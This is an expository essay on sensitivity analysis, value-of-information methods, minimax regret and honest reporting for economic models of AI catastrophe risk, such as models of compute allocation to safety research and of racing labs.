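In the example model, regressing −L on e_T gives a line that falls from 0.277 to 0.034 without crossing zero, so the estimated value of learning e_T is correctly zero. Estimating the value of learning e_C and e_T together requires a regression surface that includes their interaction. Adding a curve for e_C to a curve for e_T would give about 0.0004 instead of 0.003, because it would miss most of the harm when both are high.

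Flexible regression surfaces become harder to fit as the number of parameters in the group grows. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, report that models built from smooth curves work adequately for up to about four parameters. They warn that no regression method is always reliable and suggest comparing several. Their example, a model of air pollution and strokes, needed more than 5,000 draws.

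### When variance shares give the right priority

The two rankings differ after a small change to the example. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that safety compute achieves nothing, so that e_S is 0, and that e_S is otherwise about 0.21, which keeps its mean at 0.2. Now e_T has the largest first-order index, 0.41 compared with 0.34 for e_S, so someone choosing by variance share would measure e_T. But learning e_T alone is still worth nothing, whereas learning e_S is worth 0.006, because the lab would cancel the shift if it found that e_S was 0.

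The index can even be zero for the most valuable parameter. Straub and colleagues give an example with three systems that protect against an extreme load, costing €13 million, €15 million and €17 million. The second has the lowest expected total of cost and damage. Once the buyer has chosen it, the strength of the first system has no effect on the damage, so its index is zero. Yet learning the first system's strength before buying is worth €459,000, the most of any parameter, because the buyer would save €2 million by choosing that system if it were strong enough. Learning the second system's strength is worth €81,000.

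The two approaches agree exactly when the task is to report a single estimate and the penalty is the square of the error. The best estimate is then the mean, the expected penalty is the variance, and a parameter's share of the value of perfect information equals its first-order index. Tadepalli's recommendation to measure efficiency progress is therefore reasonable if the aim is to better forecast whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. A government or lab choosing a policy would need to check whether that forecast could change its choice.

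The rankings also tend to agree when two options are almost equally good. Suppose the shift had other drawbacks that the lab considered as bad as a 0.15 rise in log hazard. Its expected net payoff would be only 0.006, and learning e_S, e_T or e_C would be worth 0.067, 0.028 or 0.018 respectively, which is also how their first-order indices rank them. When the decision is this close, the value of learning a parameter is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the expected payoff across that parameter's possible values, and the first-order index is proportional to the square of that standard deviation. The analyst has to calculate the index for the difference between the two options' payoffs, because an index for only one option can miss what matters to the decision, as it does for the protection systems.

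### Cost, time and feasibility

EVPPI is an upper limit on the value of studying the parameter, because real studies leave some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information applies the same calculation to the data a particular study would produce. Jackson and colleagues subtract the study's cost from this value to decide whether the study is worthwhile and how large it should be.

A study that removes more variance may be worth less. A study that showed only whether e_S is above or below 0.2 would remove three quarters of the variance in e_S but would be worth nothing, because the lab would expect the shift to reduce hazard even if e_S were in the lower half, where it averages 0.1. A study that showed only whether e_S is above or below 0.1 would remove 56 percent of the variance on average, but it would provide 98 percent of the value of knowing e_S exactly, because the lab mainly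 needs to know whether e_S is above or below the switching value.

The time a measurement takes also matters. If the benefit of the shift builds up evenly over the project, waiting for an exact measurement of e_S is worthwhile only if the delay is less than about 8 percent of the project's length. A longer delay loses more of the expected 0.156 than the information is worth. If the shift is easy to reverse, the lab should start it at once and run the study at the same time.

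Some parameters can't be measured before the decision is due. A lab could measure how much extra safety compute reduces failures in tests, but it would learn about e_S only to the extent that test failures track the risk of catastrophe. To estimate e_T, the lab would need to know how danger builds up over a project it has not yet carried out.

The easiest elasticity for the lab to measure is e_C, which it could estimate from its own records, but the estimate is worth nothing unless the lab also learns something about another elasticity. Learning e_C adds about 0.002 once the lab knows e_S, which is much harder to measure. Straub and colleagues leave out uncertainty that no study can remove. In their example, knowing the future maximum load would be worth €1.88 million, far more than knowing any other quantity, but nobody can know it in advance.

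### Committing to a rule before the technology is known

EVPPI requires priors, which are hard to defend for safety research, whereas minimax regret requires only a list of possible cases. An option's regret in a given case is how much worse it does than the best option for that case. The decision-maker chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest.

In the example model, shifting compute can raise log hazard by up to 0.405, while not shifting can forgo a reduction of up to 0.555. Shifting is therefore the minimax-regret choice, with a worst regret of 0.405. Learning e_S would lower the worst regret to 0.203. Learning e_T or e_C alone would leave it at 0.405, but learning both would lower it to 0.277. EVPPI follows the same pattern, but the regret figures depend only on the ends of the ranges, so a single extreme case can determine the result.

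Gan uses minimax regret to study a regulator who must fix the shares of compute before knowing how safety research works. He considers 13 possible technologies: a baseline, nine that each change one feature, and three that combine several changes. The features include the productivity of safety research, how well its lessons carry over to stronger models, and whether danger continues after development ends. Three of the technologies have a spillover, in which each unit of safety compute also counts as 0.2 units of capability research.

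The regulator's rule must stay within the 11.5 percent limit on lost customer services and the 12-month limit on delay in all 13 cases. Regret is how much higher the probability of catastrophe is under the rule than under the best constant shares a regulator could choose if it knew the technology. If customers can use all the compute freed after development, the chosen rule gives 50 percent to capability research, 14.5 percent to safety and the rest to customers. The table shows the rule's results for five of the technologies.

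| Technology | Probability of catastrophe under the rule | Regret in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 58.05% | 0.00 |
| Safety productivity at a quarter of baseline | 96.75% | 0.00 |
| Safety productivity at 1.5 times baseline | 30.71% | 0.00 |
| Spillover | 58.68% | 5.44 |
| Spillover, with safety progress growing with total compute | 36.18% | 5.90 |

The regulator's worst regret is 5.90 points. Learning in advance whether there is a spillover would reduce it to zero, but learning whether safety productivity is weak would leave it at 5.90. Ranking the two parameters by their effect on the probability of catastrophe would reverse the priority. Cutting safety productivity to a quarter raises that probability by almost 39 points, while adding a spillover to the baseline raises it by less than one.

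Without a spillover, safety productivity affects neither the speed of development nor the services that customers lose. The same rules are therefore feasible for the regulator at every productivity tested, and the same rule is best each time. With a spillover, safety compute also speeds up development, so customers lose fewer services under a given rule. A regulator who knew this could require more safety compute. The result also holds in 12 variants of the model's other parameters, where regret is between 7.2 and 10.7 points with a spillover and at most 1.13 without one.

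Gan's conclusion assumes that the regulator learns the answer free of charge and without error, and can't change the rule later. Gan tests only constant shares on a fixed grid, and a rule off the grid might do better than his informed choice. He also never lowers safety productivity to about 14 percent of baseline, the level at which weak safety research could change who should give up compute. He writes that the exercise "does not value measuring safety productivity in general".

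He also warns that measuring regret in probability shrinks differences when catastrophe is almost certain. The technology that combines a spillover with weak productivity has a regret of only 0.24 percentage points, because the probability of catastrophe is about 98 percent. In cumulative hazard, its regret is about 0.12, nearly the same as for the spillover alone. A regulator who minimised regret in hazard might therefore rank some rules differently.

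The value of learning safety productivity also depends on what the regulator has to decide. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the regulator's rule must meet its guarantees even at the lowest productivity the evidence allows. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services under the policy that works at 0.69 times the fitted productivity. If evidence showed productivity was at least the fitted value, the least costly policy of the same type would reduce that loss to 4.1 percent.

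## Reporting the result so that it is not taken for calibration

A sensitivity analysis of a model built on guesses produces tables that look like those from a model fitted to data, with central values, ranges and percentages, often to several decimal places. But the analyst of the example model gets an interval by choosing priors and running the equations, without using any observed hazard, whereas an econometrician gets one by comparing a model with observations.

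Both kinds of interval can appear in the same column of a table. Tadepalli compares his efficiency returns, one of the two ratios that must exceed one for AI progress to keep accelerating, with published estimates of the same quantity. His range is 0.45 to 2.52, and the range from research on computer chess is 0.53 to 1.12. The chess range comes from a standard error of 0.15, so it covers only the noise in one dataset. Tadepalli's range combines margins of error from several sources with a range he chose for the growth of research staff. The chess range is narrower partly because it leaves out more, including any doubt about whether chess programs are a good guide to AI research.

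### Two uses of one word

The word "calibration" adds to the confusion. An instrument maker calibrates a thermometer by marking where the mercury stands in ice water and in boiling water, whose temperatures are known. Economists who build large models of trade and taxation use the word for something weaker. They take elasticities from other studies, then solve for the remaining parameters so that the model exactly reproduces the data for one benchmark year.

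The model's exact match to the benchmark year is not evidence for the borrowed elasticities. Suppose a lab spends equal amounts on compute and research staff in that year. A modeller can reproduce that split exactly with any elasticity of substitution by adjusting the weights on the two inputs. If the price of compute then halves, compute's share of spending falls to 41 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and rises to 67 percent with an elasticity of 2.

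Kydland and Prescott (1996), in *The Computational Experiment*, defend calibration by comparing a model to a thermometer. In their view, a modeller should choose parameters so that the model gives roughly the right answer to questions whose answers are known, then use it on a question whose answer is unknown. They distinguish this from estimation because it does not aim for the best statistical fit. Every model simplifies, so a good enough test will reject any of them, but a rejected model may still answer the question it was built to answer.

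Hansen and Heckman (1996) replied in the same journal issue, in *The Empirical Foundations of Calibration*. They consider the line between calibration and estimation artificial and doubt that economists have a stock of elasticities ready to use in models. An estimate of how workers respond to wages depends on which workers the study covered and what it held constant, so it may not apply to a model of the whole economy. They also want modellers to test their models against more of the available evidence.

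The defence fails for models of AI risk because it needs questions with known answers, and nobody knows the answer to any question about the hazard. The 75 and 40 percent that Gan matches are forecasters' judgments, so matching them fits the model to opinion without any measurement of the hazard. The capability side has better evidence, because Tadepalli can take the growth of laboratory staff and of time horizons from records. Hansen and Heckman's doubt about borrowed elasticities still applies to Tadepalli's substitution elasticity, which he took from another model.

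### When a match tests nothing

Gan chooses the productivity of safety research so that a twelve-month pause leaves a 40 percent probability of catastrophe, the figure the forecasters gave. The productivity comes out at 0.086 a month, but it would have been 0.157 if they had said 20 percent and 0.037 if they had said 60 percent. With one free parameter and one target, the model could have matched even a badly mistaken forecast exactly, so the match is not evidence for the model. Gan writes, "Matching the target does not validate the hazard functions", and says the same of the returns to safety compute.

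A fit of this kind largely determines one of the main results in a related model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) studies three labs that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the danger. When the labs race, each puts half of its compute into capability research. Gan compares this with a common rule that sets the research share best for the three jointly, and asks how much of the difference comes from the contest for the prize.

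In this model, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the month cuts cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, the required cut is 0.0025. Discounting and each lab's disregard for the danger it creates for the others would together explain a requirement of only 0.0075. Gan therefore sets the strength of the contest to account for the rest, which is 94 percent of the gap between the two requirements. That percentage follows mostly from the assumption that racing labs use half of their compute for research.

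Gan points out that refitting to the same target after changing the size of the prize "cannot test" the result. The prize enters the relevant equation only multiplied by the strength of the contest, so if the prize makes up a quarter rather than half of the value at stake, refitting doubles the contest's strength and the 94 percent stays the same. The only visible change is that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning by 6 instead of 2.5. When Gan keeps the contest's strength fixed and makes the prize smaller, racing labs put only 8.4 percent of their compute into research, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent.

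Some of Gan's other variations can't change the results. The racing model fixes the labs' safety share, and Gan refits safety productivity at that share, so varying the share or the returns to safety compute leaves every number the same. He explains this, but in a table without the explanation, those rows would look like evidence of robustness.

A fit can also fail. If development at full speed takes less than about 13 months, or if its probability of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes labs choose to put half of their compute into research. Such a failure shows that the assumptions conflict, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

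### What each kind of calibration would require

Calibration tests a model when the model has to reproduce more facts than it has free parameters, or when the modeller sets some facts aside until the fitting is done. For example, a lab could estimate e_C from one project and use it to predict the length of the next. Gan says that testing his predictions about who should give up compute would require measuring research compute, customers' use and idle capacity, capability progress, and how quickly particular safety work reduces assessed hazard. The assessed hazard would still be somebody's judgment, and the records so far are poor. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its research compute comes from approximate labels covering a single week.

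Checking whether probabilities are calibrated requires a long record of forecasts, and there is no such record for a one-off catastrophe. Even if a forecaster gave a 22 percent chance to each of 100 separate events, the observed frequency would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Modellers could build a record on other questions, such as when AI systems will reach a given time horizon, but success there would be weak evidence about their hazard functions.

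### Why a share of draws is not a probability

Tadepalli reports that both of his conditions hold in 49 percent of draws, but he adds, "This share is not the probability of an SIE" (a software intelligence explosion). He describes it as a share of draws from distributions that he chose to span the published evidence. He writes that the past data are too noisy to support a precise probability, even for someone who takes the model literally.

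The example model shows how much the choice of distribution matters. Suppose one analyst gives e_S a uniform prior from 0.01 to 0.4, and another gives it a log-uniform prior over the same range, which weights every doubling equally. Hazard rises in 20 percent of the first analyst's draws and 50 percent of the second's. Both use the same equations, and neither has data to show which prior is better. Tadepalli uses both types of prior, for different inputs.

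A reader can adopt a share of draws as a personal probability only by accepting every prior, the links between the priors, and the equations. Few readers will accept all of that. A reader who gives the example's equations a weight of 60 percent, and otherwise thinks a rise in hazard is as likely as a fall, should get 0.6 × 22 + 0.4 × 50, or about 33 percent. That figure would honestly express the reader's belief, but it would still not be backed by a record of forecasts.

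### What to report, and in what order

A sound report first states the output, the decision it should inform, and what any percentage is a percentage of. In Gan's main comparisons, customers may lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during development. That is 0.37 percent of their services over five years, because compute and model quality keep growing. A summary that left out the period could mislead readers by a factor of 31.

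The next item is a table that sorts every number by its origin. Gan labels the inputs of the racing model this way, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* has a similar table. The examples below come from the racing model.

| Kind of number | Examples | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Source judgment | Development takes 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe | The AI Futures Project's worked example |
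| Assumption | Half of the hazard accrues with time; the 40 percent figure describes a twelve-month pause | Gan's choice |
| Fitted value | Safety productivity of 0.086 a month; contest strength of 0.075 a month | Equations that make the model match the judgments and assumptions |
| Model implication | Development takes 69 months under the common rule, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe | Everything above |

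Without such a table, readers can easily mistake an input for a finding. According to the racing paper's abstract, racing labs finish in 18 months, and a common rule would stretch this to 69. Only the 69 is a result, because Gan fitted the model to produce the 18. Models that use data also need a category for estimates, such as Tadepalli's growth rate for time horizons, which has a published confidence interval.

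Putting a similar figure next to an assumption also doesn't make it an estimate. Gan marks his 5 percent safety share as assumed and puts Anthropic's 6 percent next to it. But Anthropic's figure is a share of research compute, not of all compute. Capability and safety research together take 55 percent of all compute in Gan's model, so Anthropic's figure would correspond to about 3 percent of the total.

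The report should then give a reason for each range, even if the reason is only that the modeller found nothing better. Next, it should list the swings from varying one parameter at a time, with their switching values, and then the bundles, with the reason for moving each bundle's parameters together.

The report should also explain why the analyst treats the inputs as independent. Tadepalli draws his inputs independently "since they come from unrelated data sources". Because he states this reason, readers can find the exception, a pair of inputs that both rely on METR's timings. The report should describe any correlations and alternative equations the analyst tried, with the result for each.

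A report should state numerical error separately from uncertainty about the parameters. Besides sampling error, models that search for a good policy have another source of numerical error, because the search may miss the best policy. Gan describes most of his best rules as candidates from repeated searches, "not certified global optima".

The report should end with what the analyst did not vary. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* gives a good example in a comparison that doubles the length of development at full speed to 36 months. It lists which quantities stay fixed and which ones the author refits. It also reports the one comparison that changes direction, which assumes that safety research is half as productive as the fitted value. Enforcing the ceiling on monthly hazard then raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points in the baseline but lowers it by 0.3 percentage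 points in the slower case.

### Two reports of the example model

Every number in the following report is correct, but the report is misleading.

> We calibrated the model to the published literature and ran 100,000 simulations. Moving compute to safety research reduces cumulative hazard by 14.4 percent (90 percent confidence interval: a 36 percent fall to a 15 percent rise). The result is robust to alternative assumptions about research pace and the danger of delay. The policy has a 78 percent probability of making development safer. The effectiveness of safety compute explains 77 percent of the uncertainty, so measuring it should be the priority.

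A sound report of the same model is longer, but it still fits on a page.

> A lab is deciding whether to raise the safety share of its compute from 10 to 40 percent, and the model estimates how this would change cumulative hazard up to a fixed level of capability. All three elasticities and their ranges are assumptions, and nobody has compared the output with an observed hazard. At the central values, hazard falls by about 14 percent. The protection from safety compute, e_S, matters most. Moving it from 0 to 0.4 changes the result from a 13 percent rise to a 35 percent fall, and hazard rises if e_S is below about 0.09. The other two elasticities can reverse the result only together, for instance if both are above 0.83, which might happen if AI agents did most of the research. Hazard rises in 22 percent of 100,000 draws from independent priors. Sampling error is about 0.1 percentage points,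 but the choice of priors matters far more. The share ranges from 13 to 27 percent when two of the elasticities move together or in opposite directions, and it is 50 percent with a log-uniform prior for e_S from 0.01 to 0.4. If safety compute reduces only the danger from new capabilities, hazard rises by 2 percent at the central values and in 56 percent of draws, and the effect of time on hazard, e_T, matters most. The analysis leaves out growth in compute, the reactions of competitors, and what the lab would learn about safety from the extra time. A study of e_S would help the lab most if it could show whether e_S is below about 0.09.

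The misleading report describes the model as "calibrated", although nobody fitted it to any data. The published values nearest to e_S, Jones's 0.01 and Aschenbrenner's 0.3, are also assumptions, so citing them adds no evidence. The 100,000 simulations repeat the same guesses, though readers may mistake them for a large sample of data.

A confidence interval describes how an estimate would vary if researchers collected new data. The misleading report's interval is the middle 90 percent of the draws, and it would change if the analyst changed the priors. The decimal in 14.4 percent implies more precision than the inputs have.

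The claim of robustness is true only in the sense that neither research pace nor the danger of delay reverses the result alone. The misleading report leaves out that the two can reverse it together and that e_S can reverse it by itself. The sound report gives the ranges and the switching value, so a reader who believes e_S is 0.05 can see that the policy would backfire.

The 78 percent is a share of draws, and the sound report shows how easily it changes. The 77 percent is a share of the variance in the log change in hazard, under one set of priors and one set of equations. A different elasticity ranks first under the rival equations, so "the uncertainty" is too broad a term for the variance the analyst divided up. In the misleading report, the analyst also recommends a measurement without checking whether its result could change the lab's decision.

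### Phrases that need correcting

Careful papers can still lead to careless summaries. The corrections below use published results.

| Faulty phrase | Correction |
|---|---|
| "The funding threshold is robust." | The threshold stays between 58.9 and 67.3 percent when Gan varies the hazard assumptions, compute growth or length of development one at a time. Changing the value of customer services can move it above 200 percent. |
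| "There is a 49 percent chance of an intelligence explosion." | Both of Tadepalli's conditions hold in 49 percent of draws from the priors he chose. |
| "Efficiency progress explains 45 percent of the uncertainty." | Learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the variance in the yes-or-no result, given these priors and equations. |
| "Competition for the prize causes 91 percent of the extra risk." | Removing the contest closes 91 percent of the gap in Gan's racing model if it is the first cause removed, and 39 percent if it is the last. |
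| "The optimal policy leaves a 51 percent risk." | The best customer-funded rule that Gan found leaves 51 percent if the risk at full speed is 75 percent, and 14 percent if it is 25 percent. |

Tadepalli defines the index exactly, but his own abstract comes close to the phrase about efficiency progress. The qualification should be in the same sentence as the number, because people who quote the number rarely quote the next paragraph. Gan does this in his abstract by giving the result for both assumed levels of risk.

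The phrase "the model predicts" also needs care when the equations allow only one answer. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. Gan writes that, in his model, the accord will not slow the race. This follows from the assumption that the accord leaves each lab free to choose its research share. No change to the elasticities could reverse the result, but that does not mean the evidence for it is strong. If audits delayed releases in practice, the model could not represent the delay.

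### Auditing the model, and the case against caveats

Even a complete sensitivity analysis doesn't test whether the model addresses the right question. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2013) propose a wider check, sensitivity auditing, in *What do I make of your latinorum?* The title refers to an Italian novel in which a priest uses Latin to put off a young man who can't follow it. An auditor asks whether a model's mathematics is being used to put people off in the same way. The auditor also looks for unstated assumptions, checks whether the modellers have made the uncertainty look smaller or larger than it is, and asks whether they are answering the right question.

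An auditor would want to examine the assumption in Gan's model that the danger ends when development does. Gan states this assumption and tests the alternative. If the danger continues afterwards, the rule his regulator would choose under uncertainty leaves a 99 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 58 percent in the baseline. The funding threshold barely changes. The assumption therefore makes little difference to who should give up compute, but it matters a great deal to anyone who quotes the level of risk.

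The racing model has a different problem, which is whose payoff it counts. The common rule maximises the labs' joint payoff, which leaves out customers' gains and any losses from a catastrophe that fall on people outside the labs. Gan says that this is not a social optimum. A government that took the common rule's 69 months as a target would be choosing what is best for the labs and ignoring those other gains and losses.

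One of the auditing rules is to find the sensitive assumptions before critics do. Stern's team added a sensitivity analysis to the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, after critics had attacked its low discount rate. Saltelli and d'Hombres (2010) argue in *Sensitivity analysis didn't help* that the addition did not rescue the review's conclusions.

Caveats should be ranked by how much they change the answer. A long, unordered list protects the author but doesn't show readers what to worry about. A modeller may object that so many caveats make a model useless and send decision-makers back to intuition, where no assumptions are listed at all, and the objection is right about lists of this kind. In the example model, the rival equations matter far more than sampling error, so they belong in the summary and the sampling error can go in a note.

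Ranking also shows which caveats readers can ignore. One is the length of development in Gan's comparison of who should give up compute, because the answer is the same for any length from 9 to 36 months.

Sometimes an accurate report will say that the model can't settle the decision, though the model may still support conclusions that don't depend on the guessed numbers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that if safety research might be arbitrarily unproductive, no regulator can guarantee both a development deadline and a hazard ceiling that requires safety knowledge. The proof uses none of the scenario's percentages, but it relies on the model's equations.
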